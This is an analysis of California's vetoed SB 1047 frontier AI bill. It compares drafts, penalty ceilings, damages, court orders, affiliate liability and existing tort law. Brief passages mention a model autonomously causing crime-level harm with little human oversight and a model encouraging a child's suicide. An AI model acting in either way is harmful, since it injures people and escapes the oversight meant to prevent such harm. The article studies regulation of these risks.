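# The money at stake in California's SB 1047: liability, compute thresholds and venture portfolios

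## What SB 1047 proposed and what counts as a financial stake

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required the companies that train such models to plan and test for catastrophic misuse or malfunction, and to hold a model back if the risk was unreasonable. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Its critics included AI developers and venture capital firms, and their complaints ranged from particular penalties to the future of innovation in California. Whether a complaint concerned something that could have cost the critic money depends on what the bill required, of whom, and in which draft.

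Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, sponsored it, which in Sacramento means that they promoted it from outside the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its analysis *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, listed trade associations among the opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Wiener called the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure" in a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. In April, CalChamber (2024) had called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible".

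### Who owed what

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), in the final version that both houses passed (the enrolled text), placed most of its duties on developers. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The developer would have had to follow this plan and publish a redacted version. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a catastrophe, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. After that, the developer would have had to undergo an outside audit and submit a signed statement to the state's attorney general every year, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. The bill would also have protected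 employees who reported dangers and required operators of very large computing clusters to check the identity and purposes of customers who bought enough computing to train such a model.

All of this depended on whether a model was a "covered model". Until 2027 that meant a model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. The Assembly committee estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of that computing power. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the operations threshold, but the $100 million figure could change only with inflation or through a new law.

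Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, also created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A "developer" was a person or company that trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one on that scale. A startup that only built a product on someone else's model was not a developer, and neither was its investor.

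A "covered model derivative" was a copy of a covered model that was unmodified, combined with other software, altered by means other than fine-tuning, or fine-tuned below the scale that makes a new covered model. The enrolled text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and stayed within 3 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, the text seems to leave a copy fine-tuned for less money outside the definitions of both a covered model and a derivative. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, explained that the $10 million figure protects the person doing the fine-tuning, who has no obligations if they spend less. That leaves open whether the original developer is responsible for the cheaper copy, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can download, run and modify their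 trained parameters.

SB 1047 was concerned with "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for; the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them; and other harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause it.

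### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists twelve versions between that day and the enrolled text. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. Two Assembly committees amended it in June and early July, and a third, Appropriations, approved it on 15 August with a much larger set of changes. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day.

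Critics who wrote to the legislature in early summer were therefore objecting to a different version of the bill from the one that reached the governor. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reproduces the 3 July draft, the last before the August rewrite.

| Provision | Draft of 3 July 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance filing | Certification by a senior officer under penalty of perjury | Signed statement by a senior officer |
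| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division, with power to charge fees | No division; its main tasks pass to the Government Operations Agency |
| Civil penalties | For any violation from 2026 | Only for violations from 2026 that cause death, injury, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent risk to public safety |
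| Court orders | Only after harm or on imminent risk; shutdown and deletion named as possible orders | No such condition; shutdown and deletion not named |
| Pricing | Uniform public price list for access to covered models and computing clusters | None |
| Fine-tuning that makes a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |

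Calvin presented the August changes as answers to complaints from industry, academics and open-source developers, and most of the changes lowered someone's exposure. Reasonable care, the care a prudent developer would take in the circumstances, is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so courts and lawyers already know how to apply it. Removing the perjury clause removed a criminal risk for the officer who signed.

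Other changes had the opposite effect. Audits would have started two years earlier. The condition of harm or imminent risk was moved from court orders to penalties, which narrowed the use of penalties but, on the face of the text, gave the state more room to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. Calvin answered that California law already reserves injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) for wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. The limit on injunctions would then have come from general law and judges rather than from the bill, which is less reassuring to a company with one very expensive model.

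The $10 million floor for fine-tuning would have had little effect at first. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million to reach, three times the floor. The floor would have mattered only if computing became much cheaper or the agency lowered the operations threshold after 2027. Small companies could have relied on it in either case, because no agency could remove it.

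In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to a threshold based on size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress, but he wanted rules based on empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities. His reasons for the veto had little to do with any row of the table.

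In his veto message, Newsom did not cite any penalty, damages award or audit cost as a reason for refusing to sign. His closest reference to cost was a remark that the bill might curtail innovation. Addressing his complaint about smaller models would have meant putting duties on more companies. Newsom later convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

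### How a bill can cost money

The most visible cost is a civil penalty, paid to the state. SB 1047 capped it based on what the developer had spent on computing for the model. Damages compensate for harm, so they grow with the harm and can be much larger than a penalty. A court order may require no payment and still be the most expensive of the three. If a judge keeps a finished model off the market, the developer loses customers to competitors and can't sell a model that cost more than $100 million in computing alone.

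Developers would have had to pay for compliance whether or not anything went wrong. That includes the staff who write the protocol, the tests, the security work and the auditor's fee. The cost of delay is harder to see in the accounts. SB 1047 had no approval step, and a developer could release a model based on its own assessment, so any delay would have come from testing and documentation. For a company racing competitors, a month's delay could still cost a good deal of revenue.

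Some costs would have fallen on people who had no duties under the bill. A startup that rents a large model from its developer, or downloads one, could lose access if a court halted use of the model or if the developer chose to keep it out of California or stop publishing its parameters. The startup would then have to switch suppliers and rebuild part of its product. Its investors could lose money too, because the value of their shares depends on what buyers expect the company to earn. Buyers will pay less if they think the company may lose a supplier or will itself grow into a regulated developer. These losses are real when they happen, but predicting them requires a separate guess at each step, and a valuation can fall because people have misread a provision.

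Expected cost, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, allows a rare, large loss to be compared with a small, certain one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer faces a 1 percent chance this year of a $10 million penalty and must also pay $300,000 for an audit. The expected cost of the penalty is 0.01 × $10,000,000, or $100,000, which is less than the certain $300,000 cost of the audit. If the chance of a penalty were 5 percent, its expected cost would be $500,000, which is more than the cost of the audit. People who agree on what a bill says can therefore still disagree about its expected cost, because they estimate the probability of a violation differently.

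The expected cost can understate the stake for a company that a single judgment would bankrupt, because such a company may reasonably pay more than that to avoid the risk. Someone injured by an AI model could also sue under existing law, so the bill's share of the cost of damages is only what it would have added to the chance of losing or to the amount awarded.

### Sorting the objections

Whether an objection involves a financial stake depends on which provision the objector attacked and what that provision did in the draft at the time. An objector can talk at length about money while attacking a provision that costs nothing.

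A provision is costly if the objector could lose money or an asset under it, or would have to spend to comply. It is symbolic if it imposes no payment, duty or loss on the objector. The bill's opening findings are symbolic for everybody. For instance, they declare that AI could be used to create "novel threats to public safety and security", and a developer might resent that sentence but would owe nothing under it. Whether other provisions are costly or symbolic depends on the objector. The bill planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which the state would have had to fund. This was symbolic for most objectors, but a company that rents out computing might have faced a subsidised competitor.

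Some objections addressed a provision that was in the bill and could cost developers money. CalChamber complained, in a passage the Assembly committee quoted in June, that developers might face liability for "downstream uses over which they have no control". The developer's duties did extend to derivatives in both that draft and the enrolled text, though one can dispute how large the exposure was.

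Others addressed a costly provision that the legislature later removed. A cloud company that protested in July against the uniform price list had a real financial interest, and the requirement was gone by the end of August. Removing a provision did not always help developers, though. An early version of the bill offered a "limited duty exemption" for models that a developer could show to be harmless before training them. CalChamber called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The committee agreed that the provision made little sense and removed it in June, which left every covered model under the full set of duties.

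Some objections were to things the bill did not contain. The committee wrote that SB 1047 created no licensing regime and put no "immutable kill switch" into models that people download. The committee called the bill's demands "the bare minimum", so it was hardly neutral and its corrections need checking against the drafts. The July and August texts support it on licensing, as neither required developers to get the state's permission to train or release a model. Its claim about the kill switch holds better for some drafts than others. The 5 June draft defined a full shutdown to include copies on machines held by the developer or by any operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for certain licensed copies that CalChamber found hard to interpret. The June amendments limited the shutdown of derivatives, a term that includes plain copies, to those the developer controlled. An open-source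 programmer's complaint about a kill switch therefore had some basis at the start of June but very little by July, so how it should be classified depends on when it was sent.

Finally, an objection may not concern any particular provision. CalChamber argued in April that AI safety was a matter for the federal government, an argument that would apply to any California bill on the subject, whatever its cost. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) said that SB 1047 "would have stifled AI innovation". That may have been shorthand for a costed list of burdens or just a slogan, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone. Sorting objections by their target shows what people attacked, which is some evidence of what they stood to lose, but it doesn't establish their motives. A company may also have had good reason to leave its largest worry out of a public letter.

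## The text of the bill: what the attorney general could recover

Most of what SB 1047 could have cost a developer in court comes from section 22606 of the enrolled text. That section would have let California's attorney general sue over any violation of the bill, and it listed what a court could award: civil penalties, injunctions, damages, punitive damages, legal fees and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". Only the civil penalties had a stated cap. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) included the cap among the main takeaways of its note on the bill, but the cap was not the largest sum at risk.

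Every remedy required a violation, so the attorney general would have had to show that the developer broke a duty, for instance by ignoring its own safety and security protocol or failing to take reasonable care against a critical harm. Proof that a model had caused harm would not have been enough. Section 22606 listed four considerations for judging reasonable care: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. These were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with an excellent protocol could still have lost. The comparison with other developers also meant that a company's legal position could weaken if its competitors improved their protocols and it did not.

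### Civil penalties

The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for any later violation. The attorney general could seek a penalty only if the violation happened in 2026 or later and either caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

This trigger was far below the threshold for a critical harm, which required mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage or something comparably grave. One injured person or $50,000 of damage to a small company's servers would have been enough to satisfy the trigger.

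The gap matters less than those figures suggest, because the developer's main duties were about preventing critical harms. If a developer took reasonable care against catastrophe and followed its protocol, and a thief then used its model to steal $50,000, there would be no violation and no penalty. But if the protocol required a filter on requests for help with cyberattacks, the developer switched it off to save money, and a hacker used the model to damage those servers, the developer would have broken a duty meant to prevent catastrophes, though the harm that followed was small.

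Even then the attorney general would have had to prove causation. A critical harm was one that a model "caused or materially enabled", but the penalty clause covered only a violation that "causes" harm. If a hacker had used the model, the developer's lawyers would surely have argued that the hacker caused the damage. Late paperwork would have been even harder to punish, because a developer that published its protocol a month late would have owed no penalty if its model later hurt someone, unless the delay contributed to the injury.

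The penalty clause covered "theft" but did not specify whose property had to be stolen. The bill also required developers to protect their models from thieves. If careless security let someone copy a model's parameters, the developer might have lost its most valuable asset and also owed the state a penalty. The wording allows this reading, though a court might well have rejected it.

The ceilings for three sizes of training run are as follows.

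| Computing cost of the training run | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

Since $100 million was also the bill's cost threshold, the top row shows the lowest ceilings for a model trained from scratch. A court could have awarded less. For a covered model made by fine-tuning, the ceilings are uncertain because they depend on which costs count. Fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million, so the ceilings start at about $1 million and $3 million if only that cost counts, and at about $11 million and $33 million if the original training counts too.

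The penalty was up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for each later one, so four violations could have cost a developer as much as the computing. Section 22606 set no overall limit for developers. It also left open when one violation ended and another began, and whether a violation counted as "subsequent" if the earlier one involved a different model. An attorney general could have presented a single bad release as three violations: failing to follow the protocol, failing to put safeguards in place and releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk. If a court had accepted that count, the maximum penalty for a model with $100 million in computing costs would have been $70 million rather than $10 million.

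The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which analyzes the June draft, describes a penalty based on the cost of developing the model "excluding labor", which would have included spending on data. By July the penalty was based only on the cost of computing power, at average cloud prices. The most likely reason for the change is that computing costs are easier to prove. Developers already had to estimate almost the same figure to find out whether the bill covered their model, and an outsider can check it by multiplying the amount of computing by a market price. Salaries and data are harder to assign to a single model, because a researcher may work on several in a year and a company may use the same licensed data for all of them. A penalty that included these costs would have led to a long argument over accounting.

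Leaving them out made the penalty smaller as a share of the developer's actual spending. Using cloud prices could have had the opposite effect for a company that owned its chips. If such a company spent $60 million on a training run that would have cost $100 million in the cloud, a $10 million penalty would equal about 17 percent of its actual computing cost. The bill used prices at the time of training, so a later fall in computing prices would not have reduced the penalty.

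Wiener's later bill, SB 53, became law. Its penalty clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, however much the model cost. That is a tenth of the lowest first-violation ceiling for a model trained from scratch under SB 1047. However, the state can collect the SB 53 penalty without showing any harm, if a company fails to publish a required document or report an incident. A company more worried about paperwork mistakes than accidents therefore had less to fear from SB 1047's penalties than from SB 53's.

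### Damages, punitive damages and legal fees

The bill stated no cap on damages and did not tie them to the size of the model. A cyberattack that barely qualified as a critical harm by cost would have caused $500 million of damage, which is 50 times the maximum penalty for a first violation involving a $100 million model and five times the maximum for a $1 billion model.

The bill is less clear about whose losses the attorney general could have recovered. An older passage, which the California Legislature's *Bill Text* shows struck out of the July draft, allowed damages "to persons aggrieved". The enrolled text has only the words "monetary damages". The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes these as a way to redress the harm that violations cause, which suggests that the sponsors had victims in mind. Yet the bill contained no procedure for paying victims. It directed penalties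 into a state fund for law enforcement but did not specify where damages would go. The exposure would have been much smaller if a court had limited damages to the state's own losses, such as damaged public property and emergency response costs, than if it had included the losses of every affected Californian.

Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the defendant. SB 1047 would have allowed them under section 3294(a) of California's Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Ordinary carelessness does not meet that standard, but hiding a serious danger found in testing might. The bill would have made such conduct easier to prove by requiring developers to keep detailed test records and give the attorney general the unredacted protocol and audit report on request.

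A court could also have ordered a losing defendant to pay the state's legal fees and costs, but Section 22606 did not let a winning developer recover its own. In a long technical case, that difference could have pushed a developer to settle even if it thought it would probably win.

### Orders to withdraw a model

Section 22606 allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" (a declaratory ruling settles what the law requires without ordering anyone to act). The August amendments had removed the requirement of harm or imminent risk for court orders, so the state could have asked for one before anyone was hurt. Such a request and a penalty for an imminent risk are both pre-harm enforcement. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that the attorney general could hold developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat,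 which is roughly right for penalties but not for court orders.

The attorney general's strongest ground for having a model withdrawn would have been the bill's ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a court agreed that a developer had broken this ban, the obvious remedy would have been to take the model off the market. Pillsbury wrote that a model's commercial or public use might be suspended until the developer showed full compliance. Section 22606 contains no such wording, but a court could have ordered this kind of suspension under a general power to grant injunctions.

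Other orders would have cost little to obey. A commenter on the *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a developer that published no safety protocol would violate the statute and could face an injunction. Presumably the court would order it to publish one. Orders to repair a safeguard or switch off one feature fall between that and a withdrawal. A judge who could remove the danger with a narrow order would have had little reason to choose a broad one. A late document would also rarely threaten irreparable injury, which California law requires for an injunction.

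The cost of a withdrawal depends on how much the model earns and how long the order lasts. If a model cost $100 million in computing and brings in $50 million a month, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $10 million, about six days of revenue. A three-month withdrawal would cost the developer $150 million in revenue, 15 times as much. If the computing had instead cost $1 billion, with the same revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $100 million, and a withdrawal would have to last more than two months to cost more than that.

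Withdrawing a model costs a developer more than the maximum penalty for a first violation once the lost sales exceed 10 percent of the model's computing cost. If a model earns back its computing cost in ten months, lost sales reach that level after one month and reach the 30 percent maximum for a later violation after three months.

Lost revenue is only a rough measure of the damage. The developer would save the cost of running the model, and some customers might accept an older one, but customers who moved to a competitor might not come back. The ban also covered the developer's own use of a dangerous model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so an order could have stopped staff from using it in their work. Because courts can issue temporary injunctions before a trial, some of these losses could have begun before the state had proved its case.

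A permanent withdrawal would have cost the developer all the model's future earnings. Companies that spend more than $100 million on computing normally expect to earn at least that much back. For a newly released model, the expected loss from a permanent order would therefore probably have been at least ten times the maximum first penalty.

### Contracts and corporate structure

A developer facing losses of this size might try to make someone else pay. Software companies' terms of service often include an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover certain legal costs. SB 1047 voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation, obstructed its enforcement, or shifted it to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products. This applied to both negotiated contracts and standard terms that customers must accept as they are.

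This clause would have protected developers' customers at the developers' expense. A developer could not have used its terms of service to make a startup that built its product on a covered model pay the developer's penalty, which would also have benefited the startup's investors. The publisher of an open-weight model could not have used its licence to pass its liability under the bill on to people who downloaded the model.

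The clause covered only liability under SB 1047, so a developer could still have asked customers to indemnify it against other claims. It also seems to have left developers free to share risk with their own suppliers, because a security contractor that agreed to pay for its mistakes would be doing so in exchange for a fee rather than for access to the model.

A large company could also try to avoid liability by training a model in a subsidiary that owned almost nothing else, then letting the subsidiary go bankrupt after a large judgment. SB 1047 directed courts to ignore the legal separation between such affiliated companies and make them jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the whole debt from any one of them. Courts were to do this only if the companies had taken steps, when they set up the structure, to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability, and the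 resulting structure obstructed the recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief.

Earlier wording required only that someone had taken such steps. By July, the bill required that the affiliated companies themselves had taken them and that the obstacle to recovery resulted from those steps. The enrolled text widened the clause again by adding damages to the kinds of recovery it protected. Pillsbury's summary reports that courts would disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated entities liable, but omits both conditions. An investor who read only that summary could easily have concluded that owning part of a developer was enough to make it liable.

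The bill was very unlikely to make an ordinary minority investor liable. It did not define "affiliated", but in company law the word usually refers to companies under common control, or to a company and whoever controls it. A venture capital fund with a 10 percent stake and no control fits neither case. Even if a court had read the term more broadly, the state would still have had to show that the fund helped to design a structure meant to avoid liability. The bill's definition of a "person" included groups acting in concert, but an investor that only funds a training run does not perform it.

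The investor could still have lost money as a shareholder. If a company paid a $30 million penalty, a fund that owned 10 percent of it would lose about $3 million in the value of its shares. If the company failed, the fund could lose its whole investment, but the state would have no claim on the fund's other assets. An investor that controlled the developer was in a different position, because the clause targeted parent companies that had put a risky model into an empty subsidiary.

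### Cluster operators, auditors and the right to sue

Computing-cluster operators that failed to check their customers faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one. The bill capped total penalties for related violations at $10 million, which an operator would reach only after about a hundred violations. The attorney general did not have to show harm. The same amounts appear to have applied to auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the auditing rules.

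One part of the clause penalises auditors for breaching a paragraph that requires developers to publish the audit report. The ban on misrepresentation by auditors is in the next paragraph. The cross-reference was probably a mistake, since Calvin described the penalty as one for auditors who knowingly make material misrepresentations. It would have mattered little, because a knowing misrepresentation is intentional and another part of the clause covers it. More importantly for operators and auditors, the $10 million limit applied only to penalties. Section 22606 did not limit damages to cases against developers, so an operator that contributed to a disaster by ignoring its duties could have faced a much larger claim.

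The bill set a separate penalty for violating the whistleblower rules. The sponsors' summary gives it as $50,000, but the enrolled text refers to section 1102.5(f) of the Labor Code, which sets a maximum of $10,000 per violation.

Only the attorney general could sue under section 22606. The July version of the bill would also have let the state's Labor Commissioner enforce the whistleblower rules, according to a committee summary in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), but the enrolled text removed that power. Employees harmed by a breach of those rules could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. The bill gave injured members of the public, customers, competitors and shareholders no right to sue, though they kept any claims they had under other laws.

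Only the attorney general could have sued under section 22606, which reduced the bill's expected cost without changing the size of any award. The text said the attorney general "may" sue, so the office could choose its cases and ignore minor breaches. Private lawyers could not have brought class actions under the section in the hope of a settlement, so a developer's risk would have depended on the attorney general's priorities and budget.

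### The largest loss from each provision

The table below ranks each item by the largest possible loss, regardless of how likely it was. The top two rows could switch places for a model with very high earnings. Legal fees had no stated cap but rank near the bottom because they depend on what the state spends on a case. The clauses on contracts and affiliated companies created no new debt but determined who would have to pay, so their cost depends on the awards ranked above them.

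| Rank | Provision | Who could lose money | Largest possible loss | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damages and punitive damages | Developer, cluster operator or auditor | No stated cap; could exceed $500 million after a critical harm | A violation that caused a loss |
| 2 | Order withdrawing a model | Developer | No stated cap; everything the model would still have earned | A violation and a threat of irreparable injury |
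| 3 | Liability of affiliated companies | Companies affiliated with the developer | Whatever the developer could not pay | A structure set up to avoid liability that blocked recovery |
| 4 | Ban on shifting liability to users | Developer | The money it could otherwise have recovered from customers | A contract that tried to shift the liability |
| 5 | Penalty for a later violation | Developer | 30% of computing cost: $300 million on a $1 billion model | Harm, theft or imminent risk |
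| 6 | Penalty for a first violation | Developer | 10% of computing cost: $100 million on a $1 billion model | Harm, theft or imminent risk |
| 7 | Penalties for cluster operators and auditors | Cluster operator or auditor | $10 million for related violations | A violation, with no harm required |
| 8 | The state's legal fees and costs | Whoever lost the case | No stated cap; limited by the cost of the case | A successful lawsuit by the state |
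| 9 | Whistleblower penalty | Developer or contractor | $10,000 per violation | A breach that also violated the Labor Code |

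## Tort law and insurance: how much liability the bill added

Damages were potentially the largest sum a developer could have lost under SB 1047. Even without the bill, though, a developer whose model hurt someone could owe damages under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. In the summer of 2024, the bill's author and one of its main opponents gave opposite accounts of how much liability the bill would add, largely because they disagreed about how much liability developers already had.

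### What a developer already owed

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code requires everyone to take care not to injure others. The California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 bill on AI lawsuits describes this duty as the root of the state's tort system. Software companies are not exempt. The policy writer Dean Ball observed in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from claims over what their users post, does not cover software in general.

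*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for the research organisation RAND, applied these rules to AI and found that developers face "considerable liability exposure", particularly if they release models without rigorous safety procedures. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan wrote that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Products liability is stricter in some respects and might also apply, but no state court had clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

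A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a hacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network and disable equipment, and patients die. The hacker may be abroad or have no money, so the families sue the model's developer.

Plaintiffs must show that the developer owed them a duty of care. According to the RAND primer, most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrongdoing if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. Developers publicly discuss this kind of misuse and build safeguards against it, so they would struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. But some courts require more than ordinary foreseeability, and a judge can rule that there was no duty if liability would have bad consequences for the community. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have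 driving licences. A developer would surely cite *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), in which the California Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a sound component liable for a dangerous product that someone else had built with it, partly because the maker could hardly have insured against every such hazard.

The families must then prove breach, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts give a lot of weight to industry practice, so if most developers test their models for hacking ability before release and this one did not, the omission is strong evidence of negligence. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil still expects breach to be extremely hard to prove, because the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and "don't build the model" does not count as one. But Ramakrishnan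 thinks plaintiffs will probably find enough evidence of carelessness in cases where a model behaves outrageously, such as by encouraging a child to commit suicide, although the expense of finding it lowers the settlement they can expect. The hospital case is harder because the model's answers to the hacker may have looked like ordinary programming help.

Causation raises two problems. If the hacker could have carried out the same attack with another model or a search engine, the developer's carelessness made no difference and the claim fails. The developer would also argue that the hacker's crime was an independent cause of the deaths. AB 316, a 2025 California law, removed a related defence by barring developers from avoiding liability by pleading that their AI acted autonomously. That would not help the hospital's patients, because a person chose the target. TechNet and the Chamber of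 Progress, which had also opposed SB 1047, objected that the change would lead to greater liability, according to the California Assembly analysis.

Finally, the damage must be a kind that negligence law covers. Deaths, injuries and broken equipment qualify, but financial loss alone usually does not, because people have a duty to protect others from purely economic harm only in narrow circumstances. If the attack had only frozen the hospital's billing system and cost it $500 million in revenue, the hospital might have recovered nothing from the developer, even if it proved the developer was careless.

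Tort law varies by state, so an attack that hurt people in twenty states could bring lawsuits in many of them under different rules. The RAND primer warns that the cost and risk of such cases give developers and their insurers a strong reason to settle before a verdict.

### Whether the liability was new

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that "SB 1047 creates new civil liability." The firm argued that existing tort liability was limited because contracts between developers and users govern most software. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which a homeowner sued his bank for carelessly handling his request to change the terms of a mortgage. The California Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim under a rule that bars such claims for purely economic loss between parties to a contract.

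The rule has little to do with most of the harms in SB 1047. The hospital's patients have no contract with the developer, and death is not an economic loss. According to a May 2024 article on the legal website Lawfare, the general duty of care does not come from a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it, and a company owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

The argument that the bill added liability is much stronger for a cyberattack that causes huge financial losses but no physical damage. The enrolled text let the attorney general recover "monetary damages" without excluding economic loss. A court might still have applied the usual limits on recovering such losses. Otherwise, the state could have recovered money that nobody could have won in an ordinary negligence case.

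Andreessen Horowitz also counted the bill's audits, protocols, penalties and court orders as an expansion of liability. These were new, and the state could have acted on an imminent risk, whereas someone suing for negligence can't collect damages until an injury has occurred. But hiring an auditor is a compliance cost, which developers would have paid even if no court ever held them liable. Counting it as civil liability made the increase in exposure to lawsuits look larger than it was.

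Wiener (2024) had argued the opposite a month earlier in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He wrote that any injured party could already sue a developer of any size, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047, and only over the largest models. He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than liability under existing law.

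That comparison does not answer the objection, because a narrow liability on top of a broad one still adds liability, and section 22608 of the enrolled text kept every existing right and remedy in place. Wiener also wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but the bill contained no such limit. Three weeks later, the AI developer Anthropic (2024) complained that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred", which was true of the July draft. The August amendments narrowed the penalties but did not make them depend on a catastrophe.

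Anthropic's account of the bill was closer to Wiener's than to the investors'. In the July letter, which asked for extensive amendments, it described the bill as "mostly a way of strengthening and clarifying existing tort law". It argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, who had no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought the developer should have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. In August, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill "clarifies existing tort law" so that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream harms.

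Whether a statute spelling out a developer's duty to the hospital's patients would have been "strengthening" or "clarifying" liability depends on how courts would have ruled without it. If they would have found that duty anyway, the statute would only have clarified the law; otherwise, it would have created liability. Nobody could settle this in 2024, because courts had barely begun to hear such cases. That October, the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of American law, approved a project to develop principles for AI liability, which suggests that specialists also considered the question open.

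A 2025 California bill, SB 813, provides some indirect evidence that developers were exposed to liability even without SB 1047. It offered civil immunity to developers whose models a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Immunity would have been a weak inducement if nobody could sue them. On the whole, Wiener and Anthropic had the stronger argument about deaths, injuries and property damage, but Andreessen Horowitz had a point about purely financial losses and enforcement before any harm.

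### The protocol as evidence

The bill would also have affected lawsuits that did not involve the attorney general. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the risks of frontier AI development, describes developers' practices as often highly opaque, which is a serious obstacle to a plaintiff trying to prove carelessness. SB 1047 would have made developers publish protocols that a plaintiff could use as a starting point, and the plaintiff could then have asked a court to order the developer to hand over its test records.

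Anthropic described the protocols as public documents setting out what companies believe to be a reasonable standard of care. In the hospital case, the families' lawyers could have compared the developer's protocol with its competitors' and with what the developer actually did. If they could show from the records that staff had switched off a safeguard the protocol required, breach would have been fairly easy to prove. If the developer had fully followed a strong protocol, its own lawyers would have shown the jury the same document in its defense. The bill could therefore have lowered the expected cost of lawsuits for a careful developer while raising it for a careless one.

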